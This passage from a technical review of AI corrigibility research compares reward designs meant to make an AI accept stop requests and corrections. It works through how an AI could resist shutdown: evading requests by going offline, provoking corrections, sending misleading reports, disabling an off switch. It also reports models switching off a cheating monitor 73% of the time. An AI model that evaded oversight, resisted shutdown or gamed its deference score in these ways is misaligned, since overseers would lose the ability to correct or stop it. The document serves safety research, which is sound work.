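If the right weight is hard to calculate, a designer might choose an enormous one to be safe. Nayebi's design, for instance, relies on large gaps between weights. The danger of an enormous weight depends on what the code rewards. In the original table, the AI gets a reward of 1 unless it has refused a request, so it gets the reward for EVADE too.

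Suppose the AI receives the deference reward $w$ only when it obeys a stop request. EVADE then earns 12, finishing the experiment with no interruption earns 13, and obeying a stop request earns $4 + w$. The AI obeys if $w$ is above 9, but it is then also better off interrupted than left alone. If provoking a request loses it $c$ points, it will provoke one once $w$ exceeds $9 + c$. The only safe weights therefore lie between 9 and $9 + c$, and $c$ could be very small for an AI that can worry its supervisor with a single remark.

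Rewards for accepting milder kinds of correction have the same problem. An AI rewarded for following orders has a reason to ask for orders it doesn't need, and one rewarded for accepting corrections could make small mistakes on purpose.

Soares and colleagues proved that the reward for obeying their shutdown button has similar limits, even when influencing the button makes normal operation less valuable to the AI. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50%, and the AI can change that chance to 10% or 90% by an action that lowers the value of normal operation by 1. It will prevent presses if the reward is below 7.75, cause them if it is above 10.25, and leave the button alone in between. If the action lowers the value by only 0.1, that safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A more persuasive AI, which could influence the button with less loss, would therefore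 need a more precisely chosen reward.

Thorstad describes a related theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that can influence its shutdown button will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. A deference drive that gave tampering itself a low score would break this assumption, so the theorem does not rule out such a drive. But the drive would have to recognize tampering, and the reward code failed to recognize EVADE as tampering.

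Some philosophers worry less about making the deference reward too large. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building AIs that want to be shut down, and argues that their incentive to manipulate people is not so serious because such an AI will press its own off switch if it can reach it. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an AI never encourage shutdown requests, since encouraging one could be desirable if the AI's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. These arguments are reasonable for an AI whose main danger is that it might escape control, but they help less with an assistant that is supposed to do useful work and keeps finding reasons to be interrupted.

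### Rescaling the rewards

Some of the difficulty comes from the sizes of the rewards, which designers can standardize before adding the rewards together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models trained on several rewards at once.

GRPO is a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step, which loses information. For example, suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. That answer gets an advantage of −0.71, and the other gets 0.71 whether it passes one test (a total of 1) or both (a total of 2).

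GDPO standardizes each reward separately and then adds up the results. For answer $j$,

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

In the example, the answer that passes both tests now gets a sum of 1.41. A final step then standardizes these sums across the whole training batch.

This would remove the effect of tripling the task reward, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both triple. If STOP and CONTINUE were the two answers, task, curiosity and social reward would each add 0.71 to CONTINUE, and deference would add $0.71w$ to STOP. Any $w$ above 3 would give STOP the higher score, however large the task reward. The formula also limits the effect of extreme rewards, so in a group of 16 answers, no reward can add more than 3.75 times its weight to an answer's score.

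Liu and colleagues found that GDPO usually worked better than GRPO. They trained a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. On AIME competition problems, accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and the share of overlong answers was 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. A few of the mathematics comparisons favored GRPO by less than a percentage point. On a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs.

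None of these rewards gave the model a reason to resist correction. The experiments also showed that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. For a larger DeepSeek model, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the model tended to maximize it whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by giving the easier reward only when the model also earned the harder one. A deference reward that is easy to learn might seem well weighted early in training, before the model has learned how much it could earn by refusing to defer.

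Rescaling can make a trivial social reward count as much as a large task reward, because standardization gives both the same spread. The deference reward also adds nothing to the training signal if every answer in a group defers or if every answer refuses. EVADE still beats STOP. The method remains a weighted sum, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a search agent, describes it that way.

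It is also unclear how to apply the method to a brain-like AI. Such an AI relies on a learned value function, which GRPO avoids by comparing answers within a group. The AI could instead standardize its rewards against its past experience, but an unusually large opportunity would still produce an unusually large standardized reward.

### Raising the weight until the AI defers enough

Designers could instead specify how often the AI must defer and let training find the weight. This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that earns as much as possible from the other drives while its average deference score stays at or above a required level $d$:

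$$\max_\pi\; G(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \ge d$$

A standard way to solve this is to maximize $G + \lambda D$, where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - D)\big)$$

The weight rises when the AI defers less than required and falls when it defers more, at a speed set by $\eta$. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists Lagrangian relaxation, a method of this kind, among the ways researchers combine rewards for language models.

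Suppose the only plans are STOP and CONTINUE, the required level is 0.95, and $\eta$ is 1. If the AI always picks the best plan at the current weight, each refusal raises the weight by 0.95 and each deferral lowers it by 0.05. The weight climbs to about 9 and stays near there, with one refusal for every 19 deferrals. If the task rewards then triple, the weight climbs to about 21 without anyone recalculating it. This improves on a fixed weight, but the climb takes about 13 more refusals, and even one refusal by a powerful AI might be unacceptable.

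The requirement also applies only to the average. If deferring loses the AI 1 point in each of 95 conflict cases and 100 points in each of five others, any weight between 1 and 100 makes it defer in the 95 and refuse in the five. The AI then meets the 95% requirement exactly, yet refuses in every case where it has a lot to gain by refusing. Requiring 100% would stop the weight from ever falling, but the weight would still rise only after a refusal, and it could end up high enough to make the AI seek out requests.

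EVADE is an even bigger problem here than with a fixed weight. Once the weight passes 1, the AI chooses EVADE, which the reward code scores as perfect deference. The weight then drifts back below 1, the AI refuses once, and the cycle repeats. The AI never actually stops, yet measured deference averages 95% and the weight never gets near 9.

A moving weight also doesn't reliably find compromises such as saving the data before stopping. With a required deference level of 0.8, the weight would settle around 10, and the AI would alternate between ignoring requests and stopping immediately. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that changing the weights during language-model training found better trade-offs than fixed weights, and in fewer steps. However, that work changes the weights to explore trade-offs, not to enforce a minimum level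 of deference. If designers freeze the weight when training ends, the result is again a fixed weighted sum, with a margin that later opportunities can exceed.

### Canceling the gain from resisting

All of these methods try to outweigh the AI's reasons for resisting, whereas utility indifference tries to remove them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would take control of the detonator unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. Armstrong showed how to make the AI indifferent in this way, without understanding its goal, by adding a correction to the value of every outcome in which the explosion happens.

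Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the AI's normal goal and $U_S$ a goal that favors shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the action it took beforehand and

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The correction makes the two cases equally valuable on average. It doesn't depend on what the AI does after the press, so $U_S$ still leads the AI to shut down.

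In the interrupted experiment, staying online and working earns 13 if no request comes. If one comes, stopping earns 4 and the correction adds 9. This is the same 9 as before, but the AI now calculates it, so it would rise to 21 if the task rewards tripled. Going offline earns only 12, so the AI stays online and stops when asked. This rule leads to STOP even though EVADE is available, which a weighted sum doesn't do at any weight.

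The rule has serious flaws, most of which Soares and colleagues identified themselves. One is that the AI will not give up anything to preserve its shutdown behavior. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machines obey a stop command. *Human Control* (2023) also warns that such agents may build incorrigible subagents, and finds that utility indifference gives only a weak shutdown guarantee, which holds under several conditions.

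Another flaw is that the AI behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the AI builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Under the rule, building the arm is therefore worth 10.

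Attempts to repair the rule have had further problems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a version in which the AI treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. The AI might then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that calculates the compensation only once the AI has reached the point where someone may press the button, but the AI may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point. If designers keep the AI exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined.

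Armstrong advised great care with any AI that can rewrite its own goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies an incentive for an AI to manipulate people into making dangerous amendments when its design lets them amend its goal over time.

### Giving the AI a free way to refuse

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, found a different way to remove the gain from resisting. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, first lets the AI refuse any shutdown or change to its goal without penalty, which seems unwise. An AI that can do this has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent requests in some other way.

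The AI then chooses a basic action, such as staying online, together with a decision to accept or refuse any request that arrives. For each basic action $a$, it predicts the long-run reward $Q(s, a, \text{refuse})$ that its original goal would earn if it refused. It receives that prediction as its reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accept}]$$

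The AI tries to maximize only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action and before carrying it out. The rewards in the interrupted experiment are as follows.

| Basic action | Refuse if asked | Accept if asked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay online and work | 13 | $13 + \delta$ |
| Go offline and work | 12 | $12 + \delta$ |

The AI stays online and accepts the stop request. Any positive deference bonus is enough, even if the task rewards are tripled, because the bonus only has to break a tie. The AI earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

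Hudson proved that this works for any goal that does not include keeping the goal itself unchanged. If the AI's goal affects the world only through the AI's actions, the AI also performs as well as it would have with its original goal until the first request. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance, so this would be an important advantage if it held up in practice.

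#### The experiments

Hudson tested the method on agents in a small grid. Each agent earned 32 points for reaching a target, but had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for legitimate shutdown requests and the other for unauthorized ones, and each had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorized tile. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times.

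With both tiles active, agents using the transformation accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum possible, while ordinary agents accepted it in 6%. Agents that could not refuse a request pressed the button that blocked legitimate requests in 62.5% of runs, a small-scale example of EVADE.

Extra reward for accepting shutdown did little to increase acceptance. A bonus of 2 points left acceptance at 6%, and a bonus of 128, four times the reward for reaching the target, raised it only to 9%. By the margin calculation, 128 points should have been more than enough. In theory, these agents should have stepped back onto the tile until it shut them down, but they walked to the target. They may have had too little training to learn what the bonus was worth, since they had begun by practicing routes on which they refused every request. The margin describes what a fully trained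 agent would prefer, which may be quite different from what an agent does partway through training.

In a second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent stop picking unripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates, while agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but when fruit was scarce, agents with the large reward accepted only 74% of updates, compared with 95% under the transformation. The paper is inconsistent about whether the large reward made agents seek out updates. According to the main text, they often ignored ripe fruit to go after supervised unripe fruit, but according to the appendix, they did not learn to do this.

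Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1%. But that prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the result mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. Hudson notes that training on the transformed reward has not yet been tested.

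#### Where the transformation could fail

The method depends on interference leaving the AI worse off. EVADE loses to staying online only because working offline is inconvenient. If the AI could concentrate better offline and earned 11 task points there, going offline would be worth 14. The AI would then disconnect, even though it would still accept a stop request if one could reach it. Utility indifference would fail in the same way. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may block shutdown as a side effect, and recommends designing update channels so that disrupting them leaves the AI at least slightly worse off.

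Hudson extends the method to new agents by penalizing the AI for creating incorrigible ones. This assumes the designers have a list of the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson does not offer a complete definition.

The free refusal also has to be real, at least during training, so that the AI can learn what happens when it refuses. The AI must also care only about the reward for its current choice, even though that reward depends on long-range predictions. In the grid experiments, a single neural network handled these two jobs with separate outputs. A brain-like AI chooses using a learned value function that makes long-range predictions by design, so its designers would have to keep those predictions from becoming what the AI wants.

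## Strict priority for deference

With a weighted sum, designers have to set the deference weight high enough to outweigh anything the AI could gain by refusing to defer. Strict priority removes that weight. The AI compares plans on deference first and uses task, curiosity and social rewards only to choose between plans that tie, so no amount of task reward can make up for a refusal. But the method depends heavily on what counts as a tie and on whether the deference score is accurate. The evidence consists of theorems, arithmetic and experiments on small simulated agents.

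### Choosing one drive at a time

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general way to train an AI with ranked drives. The AI learns a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for each drive $i$. To choose an action, it starts with a list of everything it could do and takes the drives in order of priority:

1. It finds the highest estimate for the current drive among the actions still on the list.
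2. It removes every action that falls short of that estimate by more than a small amount $\tau$.
3. It moves on to the next drive and repeats both steps with the shorter list.

If several actions are left at the end, it picks one at random. In symbols, with $A_0$ as the full list,

$$A_i = \{\,a \in A_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\,\}$$

The amount $\tau$ is the slack. During training, the AI also tries random actions, but less and less often.

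One version of the method also changes how the AI learns its estimates. When it predicts future task reward, it considers only actions that would survive the comparison on higher drives, so the prediction excludes any reward it could earn by refusing later. The deference estimate assumes that the AI will defer as much as possible in the future. This is true, to within the slack, of an AI that puts deference first, but it can be badly wrong under a weighted sum.

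In the interrupted experiment, with no slack, STOP and EVADE both score 1 for deference and CONTINUE scores 0, so the AI rules out CONTINUE. It then compares task rewards and picks EVADE, which earns 9, over STOP, which earns 4. Multiplying the task rewards by ten still doesn't make the AI pick CONTINUE, but it never picks STOP either, because task reward decides every tie. A wider search makes this worse because it finds more plans that get the full deference score without deferring.

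Adding a drive for keeping the request channel open repairs this case.

| Plan | Deference | Channel open | Task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STOP | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| CONTINUE | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| EVADE | 1 | 0 | 9 |

STOP is now the only plan with the top score on both safety drives. The AI chooses it whichever of the two drives ranks first, as long as both rank above task. The new drive would also help a weighted sum favor STOP. But EVADE earns 8 more points than STOP from the task, curiosity and social rewards combined, so the designers would have to give the new drive a weight of more than 8 and raise that weight whenever the task rewards increase.

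The repair closes only one loophole. The AI could leave the channel open but send its supervisor a misleading report so that no request ever came. That plan would score the same as STOP on both safety drives and higher on task.

Strict priority also magnifies the effect of any mistake in the top-priority score. If the AI earns deference reward only for obeying requests, it will give up any amount of task reward to provoke a request. If the score is instead its chance of never refusing a request, it can score perfectly by switching itself off at once.

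### Ties and slack

Under strict priority with no slack, the lower-priority drives affect a decision only when options tie exactly on deference, which is very rare among learned estimates. Suppose an AI is choosing between two harmless experiments that are equally good for deference, but its estimates are 0.9993 and 0.9991. It picks the first, even if the second would earn a hundred times as much task reward.

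Better estimates would not fully solve this, because most plans really do differ slightly. A reader of Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, which summarizes his work on corrigibility, argued in a comment that an AI ranking plans by expected scores will in practice consider only its first priority, unless it is certain about everything that affects that priority. For example, if the AI could always raise the chance of receiving a stop request by one in a billion by testing its connection again, it would test the connection all day.

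Slack lets the lower drives affect which action is chosen, but it is hard to set. It has to be larger than the errors in the estimates, or the agent will miss real ties. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method learns the correct ranking if the slack is also smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", since designers can't generally know that difference in advance. If the errors are larger than the smallest difference that matters, no amount of slack will work. Designers could also set the slack as a percentage of the best score or reduce it during training, but they would still have to choose the percentage or the schedule.

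Slack also adds up. When there is too much of it, Skalse and colleagues can guarantee only that the AI's long-run loss on its first drive is no more than

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a slack of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can reach 1, which is the difference between deferring and refusing in the interrupted experiment. With a discount factor of 0.999, it can reach 10.

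The loss can build up because the AI measures slack from the best action available now, not from where it started. Suppose the slack is one percentage point, and the AI makes a hundred small changes to its computer setup that each lower the chance that a stop request gets through by half a point. If the AI can't undo the changes, the chance falls from 100% to 50% without the AI breaking its rule. Designers could prevent this by measuring the slack from a fixed starting level. The rule would then be much like constrained reinforcement learning, and the designers would have to choose a minimum level of deference.

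### What a ranking assumes

When we use an ordinary reward function, we assume that a small enough chance of something terrible can be worth taking. Decision theorists call this assumption Continuity. Formally, if a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, studied agents without this assumption. They built on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which showed that preferences satisfying the other standard assumptions can still be described by expected scores, but the scores form a ranked list. Shakerinava and colleagues added an assumption called Safety First, which says that one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, is worse than any gamble without it. Such an agent needs only two numbers. It first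 compares the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, then uses expected reward to break ties.

They also proved that, under standard conditions, at least one policy that always takes the same action in a given situation is best wherever the agent starts. Constrained reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because its best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting point. A ranked AI also has no allowance for refusing to defer, unlike one that only has to defer 95% of the time.

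However, if refusing is the terrible outcome, the AI will give up all its task reward to lower the chance of refusing from two in a million to one in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues say that rankings suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

Slack avoids this extreme behavior but breaks another standard assumption, Transitivity. Suppose the slack is 0.006 and three plans score as follows.

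| Plan | Deference | Task |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1.000 | 1 |
| B | 0.995 | 2 |
| C | 0.990 | 3 |

The AI prefers B to A because they tie on deference and B earns more task reward. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because they are too far apart on deference to tie. If it faces these choices one at a time, it can move from A to B and then to C, even though it would never choose C over A directly.

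### Training agents with ranked drives

Skalse and colleagues tested their methods in three simulations where reducing a safety cost took priority over earning reward. One method chose actions from learned estimates, as described above. The others adjusted the agent's policy directly, improving the highest-priority score first and then slowly improving the next while keeping the first close to the level it had reached. Designers did not have to specify in advance how safe the agent should be. The researchers ran each method ten times in each simulation and compared the results with those of three constrained methods.

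In the first simulation, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and received a penalty for leaving a safe region. All the ranked methods learned to be fairly safe. The one based on estimates earned about as much reward as agents trained without the safety penalty, while the others were more cautious and earned less.

In the second, the agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares and had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The method based on estimates was the safest but earned no reward, as one would expect if small differences in safety had kept the lower-priority drive from affecting the agent's choices. The other ranked methods were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either.

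The third simulation is the most worrying for deference. The agent had to drive a car through a busy intersection, with a penalty for each collision and a reward for getting across. With every method, the agent crashed about as often as one acting at random, but it still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say the ranked methods "fail gracefully" here, since the agent makes progress on its second objective when the first is too hard. For a deference drive, failing this way could be dangerous, because an AI that couldn't learn to defer would still get better at its task.

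Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, tried to enforce the ranking at each step of training. For every drive, their method calculates a gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would raise that drive's reward fastest. It then makes the change $d$ closest to the lowest drive's gradient $g_M$ that does not work against any higher drive:

$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \text{ for every drive } i$$

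For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the deference gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the task gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Following the task gradient would reduce deference, so the method moves in the direction $(0, 1)$ instead. This protects deference only for small steps, because a gradient is accurate only near the current policy. The method also picks a random number of top drives to train at each step, so that the higher drives are trained regularly.

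The researchers tested this on an agent that had to stay inside a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The new method completed all the subtasks. When the researchers swapped the order of the two goals, the agent's preference switched too. Two earlier methods for ranked drives, including one from Skalse and colleagues, did worse. With one goal, they earned more reward for reaching it but failed to avoid the obstacle. According to Qiu, Wang and colleagues, the agents trained with these methods concentrated on the goal early in training and then got stuck.

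A ranking in the training code does not guarantee that the agent learns the same ranking. Deference could be especially vulnerable, since an AI would get far more opportunities to work on its task than requests to stop.

### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi gives a much more detailed design for putting deference first. It uses five scores, listed here in order of priority. The weights are invented for illustration.

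| Score | How the AI earns it | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | $\alpha_1 = 7$ |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the off switch works stays the same; lower if it changes | −1 to 0 | $\alpha_2 = 5$ |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true; −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | $\alpha_3 = 4$ |
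| Low impact | 0 if various other goals stay as achievable as if the AI had done nothing; lower otherwise | −1 to 0 | $\alpha_4 = 3$ |
| Task | Usefulness of the result | $-B$ to $B$ | $\alpha_5 = 1$ |

The AI multiplies each score by its weight and maximizes the total, so the design is technically a weighted sum. It behaves like a ranking if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Nayebi's conditions are

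$$\text{W1:}\quad \alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\text{W2:}\quad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\text{W3:}\quad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the mildest nonzero impact penalty. With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, the example weights meet all three conditions, since $7 > 6.5$, $4 > 2.5$ and $3 > 2$.

W1 comes from comparing waiting with acting. If the AI waits instead of acting without approval, its deference score rises from −1 to 1, which is worth 14 points. In the worst case, the change also replaces a true message with a false one (a loss of 8), brings the full impact penalty (3) and moves the task score from its maximum to its minimum (2). The AI still comes out 1 point ahead. W2 does the same for lying and W3 for impact. Nayebi defines the amounts left over as

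$$\Delta_1 = 2(\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 - B\alpha_5) - \alpha_4$$

$$\Delta_2 = 2(\alpha_3 - B\alpha_5) - \alpha_4$$

$$\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$$

In the example, these are 1, 3 and 1. The weight on switch access does not appear because waiting for approval never disables the switch in Nayebi's one-round game.

His first theorem states that, under these conditions, the best policy in that game always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Only then does it maximize the task score. The second theorem allows for mistakes. If the AI's learned total is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and its plan falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, then

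$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

A failure here means that the AI acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. With the example weights, the limit is about $2.33\varepsilon$. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 12%.

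These guarantees depend on a known limit on task reward. If $B$ rises to 10 and the weights stay the same, all three conditions fail. W1, for example, would require 7 to be more than 15.5. Cutting the task weight to 0.1 would restore them. Mild side effects cause a similar problem. If $c_{\min}$ is −0.1, the task weight has to be below 0.15 even with $B = 1$. Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up to a fixed minimum penalty.

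The design handles the interrupted experiment well. CONTINUE and EVADE both involve acting without approval, so each loses 14 points on deference alone, and EVADE also loses points for switch access. The AI would propose continuing, wait for an answer and stop when told to. But the supervisor would have to approve every action, which seems impractical for an AI that makes many small decisions. Nayebi also proves that a perfectly corrigible AI can still do harm if its supervisor approves harmful actions.

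#### Many rounds

A third theorem extends the guarantee to $T$ rounds and to any sub-agents the AI creates, which Nayebi assumes inherit the same five scores. It adds a condition on each of the three margins:

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

The right-hand side is the most that a choice now could change the value of all later rounds. Nayebi doesn't work out which discount factors satisfy this condition, but a short calculation shows that they must be very low. $\Delta_3$ is always less than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition therefore requires

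$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Meeting the condition for all three margins together requires a $\gamma$ below 1/11, and the example weights require one below 1/41. At that level, the AI would hardly care about anything beyond the current round.

The version of the paper published in February 2026 keeps this condition. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Nayebi acknowledges that raising the deference weight alone can't satisfy the condition for discount factors of 1/2 or more, and proposes clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward would not raise the limit above 1/9, because the calculation above holds even if the task reward is zero.

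The theorem's limit on the chance of failure also grows very quickly:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_\gamma\, C_\Delta \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\gamma$ combines the modeling and planning errors, and $C_\Delta$ depends on how far the margins exceed what the condition requires. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes the failure probability as growing linearly, which is true for the size of the errors but not for the number of rounds, because each extra round adds a term more than nine times as large as the last. With the example weights, a discount factor of 0.02 and a combined error of one in a million, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3% over three rounds. Over four rounds it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

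Two other parts of the theorem are weak. One concerns a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how much control people have lost. Even if no failure occurs, the theorem allows up to a 98.8% chance that the meter passes 0.5 within ten rounds. The other part guarantees that people will be better off on balance, provided that every safe round is worth at least $B$. Since no round can be worth more than $B$, this condition holds only if every safe round is worth exactly $B$.

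A failed condition does not prove that an AI would misbehave, but this AI could do so when its supervisor is about to switch it off. If it waits for approval, it earns 7 deference points and no more after that. If it disables the switch, it loses at most 22 points compared with waiting: 14 for deference, 5 for switch access and 3 for impact. It can then go back to asking for approval and earn 7 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth 63, which is more than the 22 it loses, so the AI disables its off switch to keep earning deference reward.

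Nayebi told the reader who had commented on his post that the four safety scores test a single round and do not depend on predictions, so only the task score covers the long run. An AI that compared only the current round's safety scores would leave the switch alone in this example, but it would no longer maximize the long-run total that the theorem describes. The reader agreed that the formal scheme worked and said the challenge was to build an AI that is short-sighted about exactly those four scores. A brain-like AI's learned value function would make this hard, just as it would make Hudson's transformation hard.

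Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break the rules. This matters if someone tampers with the AI after its release. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and he proposes repeating such checks.

#### The result against single rewards

Nayebi's paper opens with a proof that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues across a certain class of environments. His own design also adds five scores into one number, but he argues that it escapes this problem because the gaps between the weights make the safety scores dominate the task score.

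This is correct for the one-round game, where a lie or an unapproved action always loses a fixed number of points, so large enough weights can reproduce a ranking. But the environments in the proof also contain an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any normal reward. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't reduce the incentive to take this action. In the example, the highest normal total is 12, so tampering would bring more than 24 points in every later round, a gain of more than 12 per round. Tampering could lose the AI at most 32 points in the round when it happens, while at a discount factor of 0.9 the later gains are worth more than 108 points.

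Keeping the scores separate would not help either if tampering raised all five and the AI looked far ahead. In the published version, the low-impact score can penalize changes to the AI's scoring system, but the penalty applies only once. The two results are compatible mainly because the one-round game has no tampering action and no later rounds. In 2025, Nayebi called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility, but the published version says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models, which seems a fairer description.

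### Making corrigibility the only goal

All of these schemes keep the other drives and try to rank deference above them. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, would leave the other drives out. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AIs whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such an AI would still do useful work, but only because those people wanted it done.

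In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that a goal such as curing cancer gives an AI reasons to resist correction, so an AI with both this goal and a corrigibility goal will be fragile. *0. CAST*, the overview of Harms's essays on the subject, calls it "likely a bad idea" to train for corrigibility as one desirable property among many.

The proposal has an advantage in the interrupted experiment because the AI would be running it only at its supervisor's request, so a request to stop would remove its reason to finish. Under strict priority, task reward still favors any plan that ties on deference, including EVADE. The proposal removes task reward, so nothing pushes the AI to look for such plans. But if the AI's only score were the faulty one in the table, STOP and EVADE would still tie, and it would have no reason to prefer STOP. The proposal therefore needs a much better measure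 of corrigibility than a check for refusals.

Harms wants the AI to learn a broad concept that includes obeying carefully, limiting side effects and reporting problems without being asked. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which restates the argument for a wider audience, describes this concept as simple and natural enough that current methods could probably teach it. That is plausible for an AI trained on human writing, but less clear for a brain-like AI, whose fixed reward code would have to pick out this concept.

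If a brain-like AI also needs curiosity reward early in training, as Byrnes expects, goals it formed then might remain after the designers turned that reward off. An AI rewarded only for accepting correction would lose nothing by provoking correction, because it would have no other work to give up. It would need to understand that its supervisors do not want constant interruptions.

Hudson challenges the premise that other goals are the problem. If a transformation can make almost any goal corrigible without reducing performance, designers don't need to give up the other goals. But Hudson's method has weak points. For example, it relies on interference leaving the AI worse off. Harms's proposal has had almost no experimental testing, so it is too early to say which approach is safer.

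Some people who find Harms's argument persuasive still worry about who would control such an AI, since it would have no values of its own that might lead it to refuse a harmful order. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* also expresses uncertainty about corrigibility as a long-term strategy and presents it as a way to gain time while the risk from AI is acute.

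## Vetoes and gates

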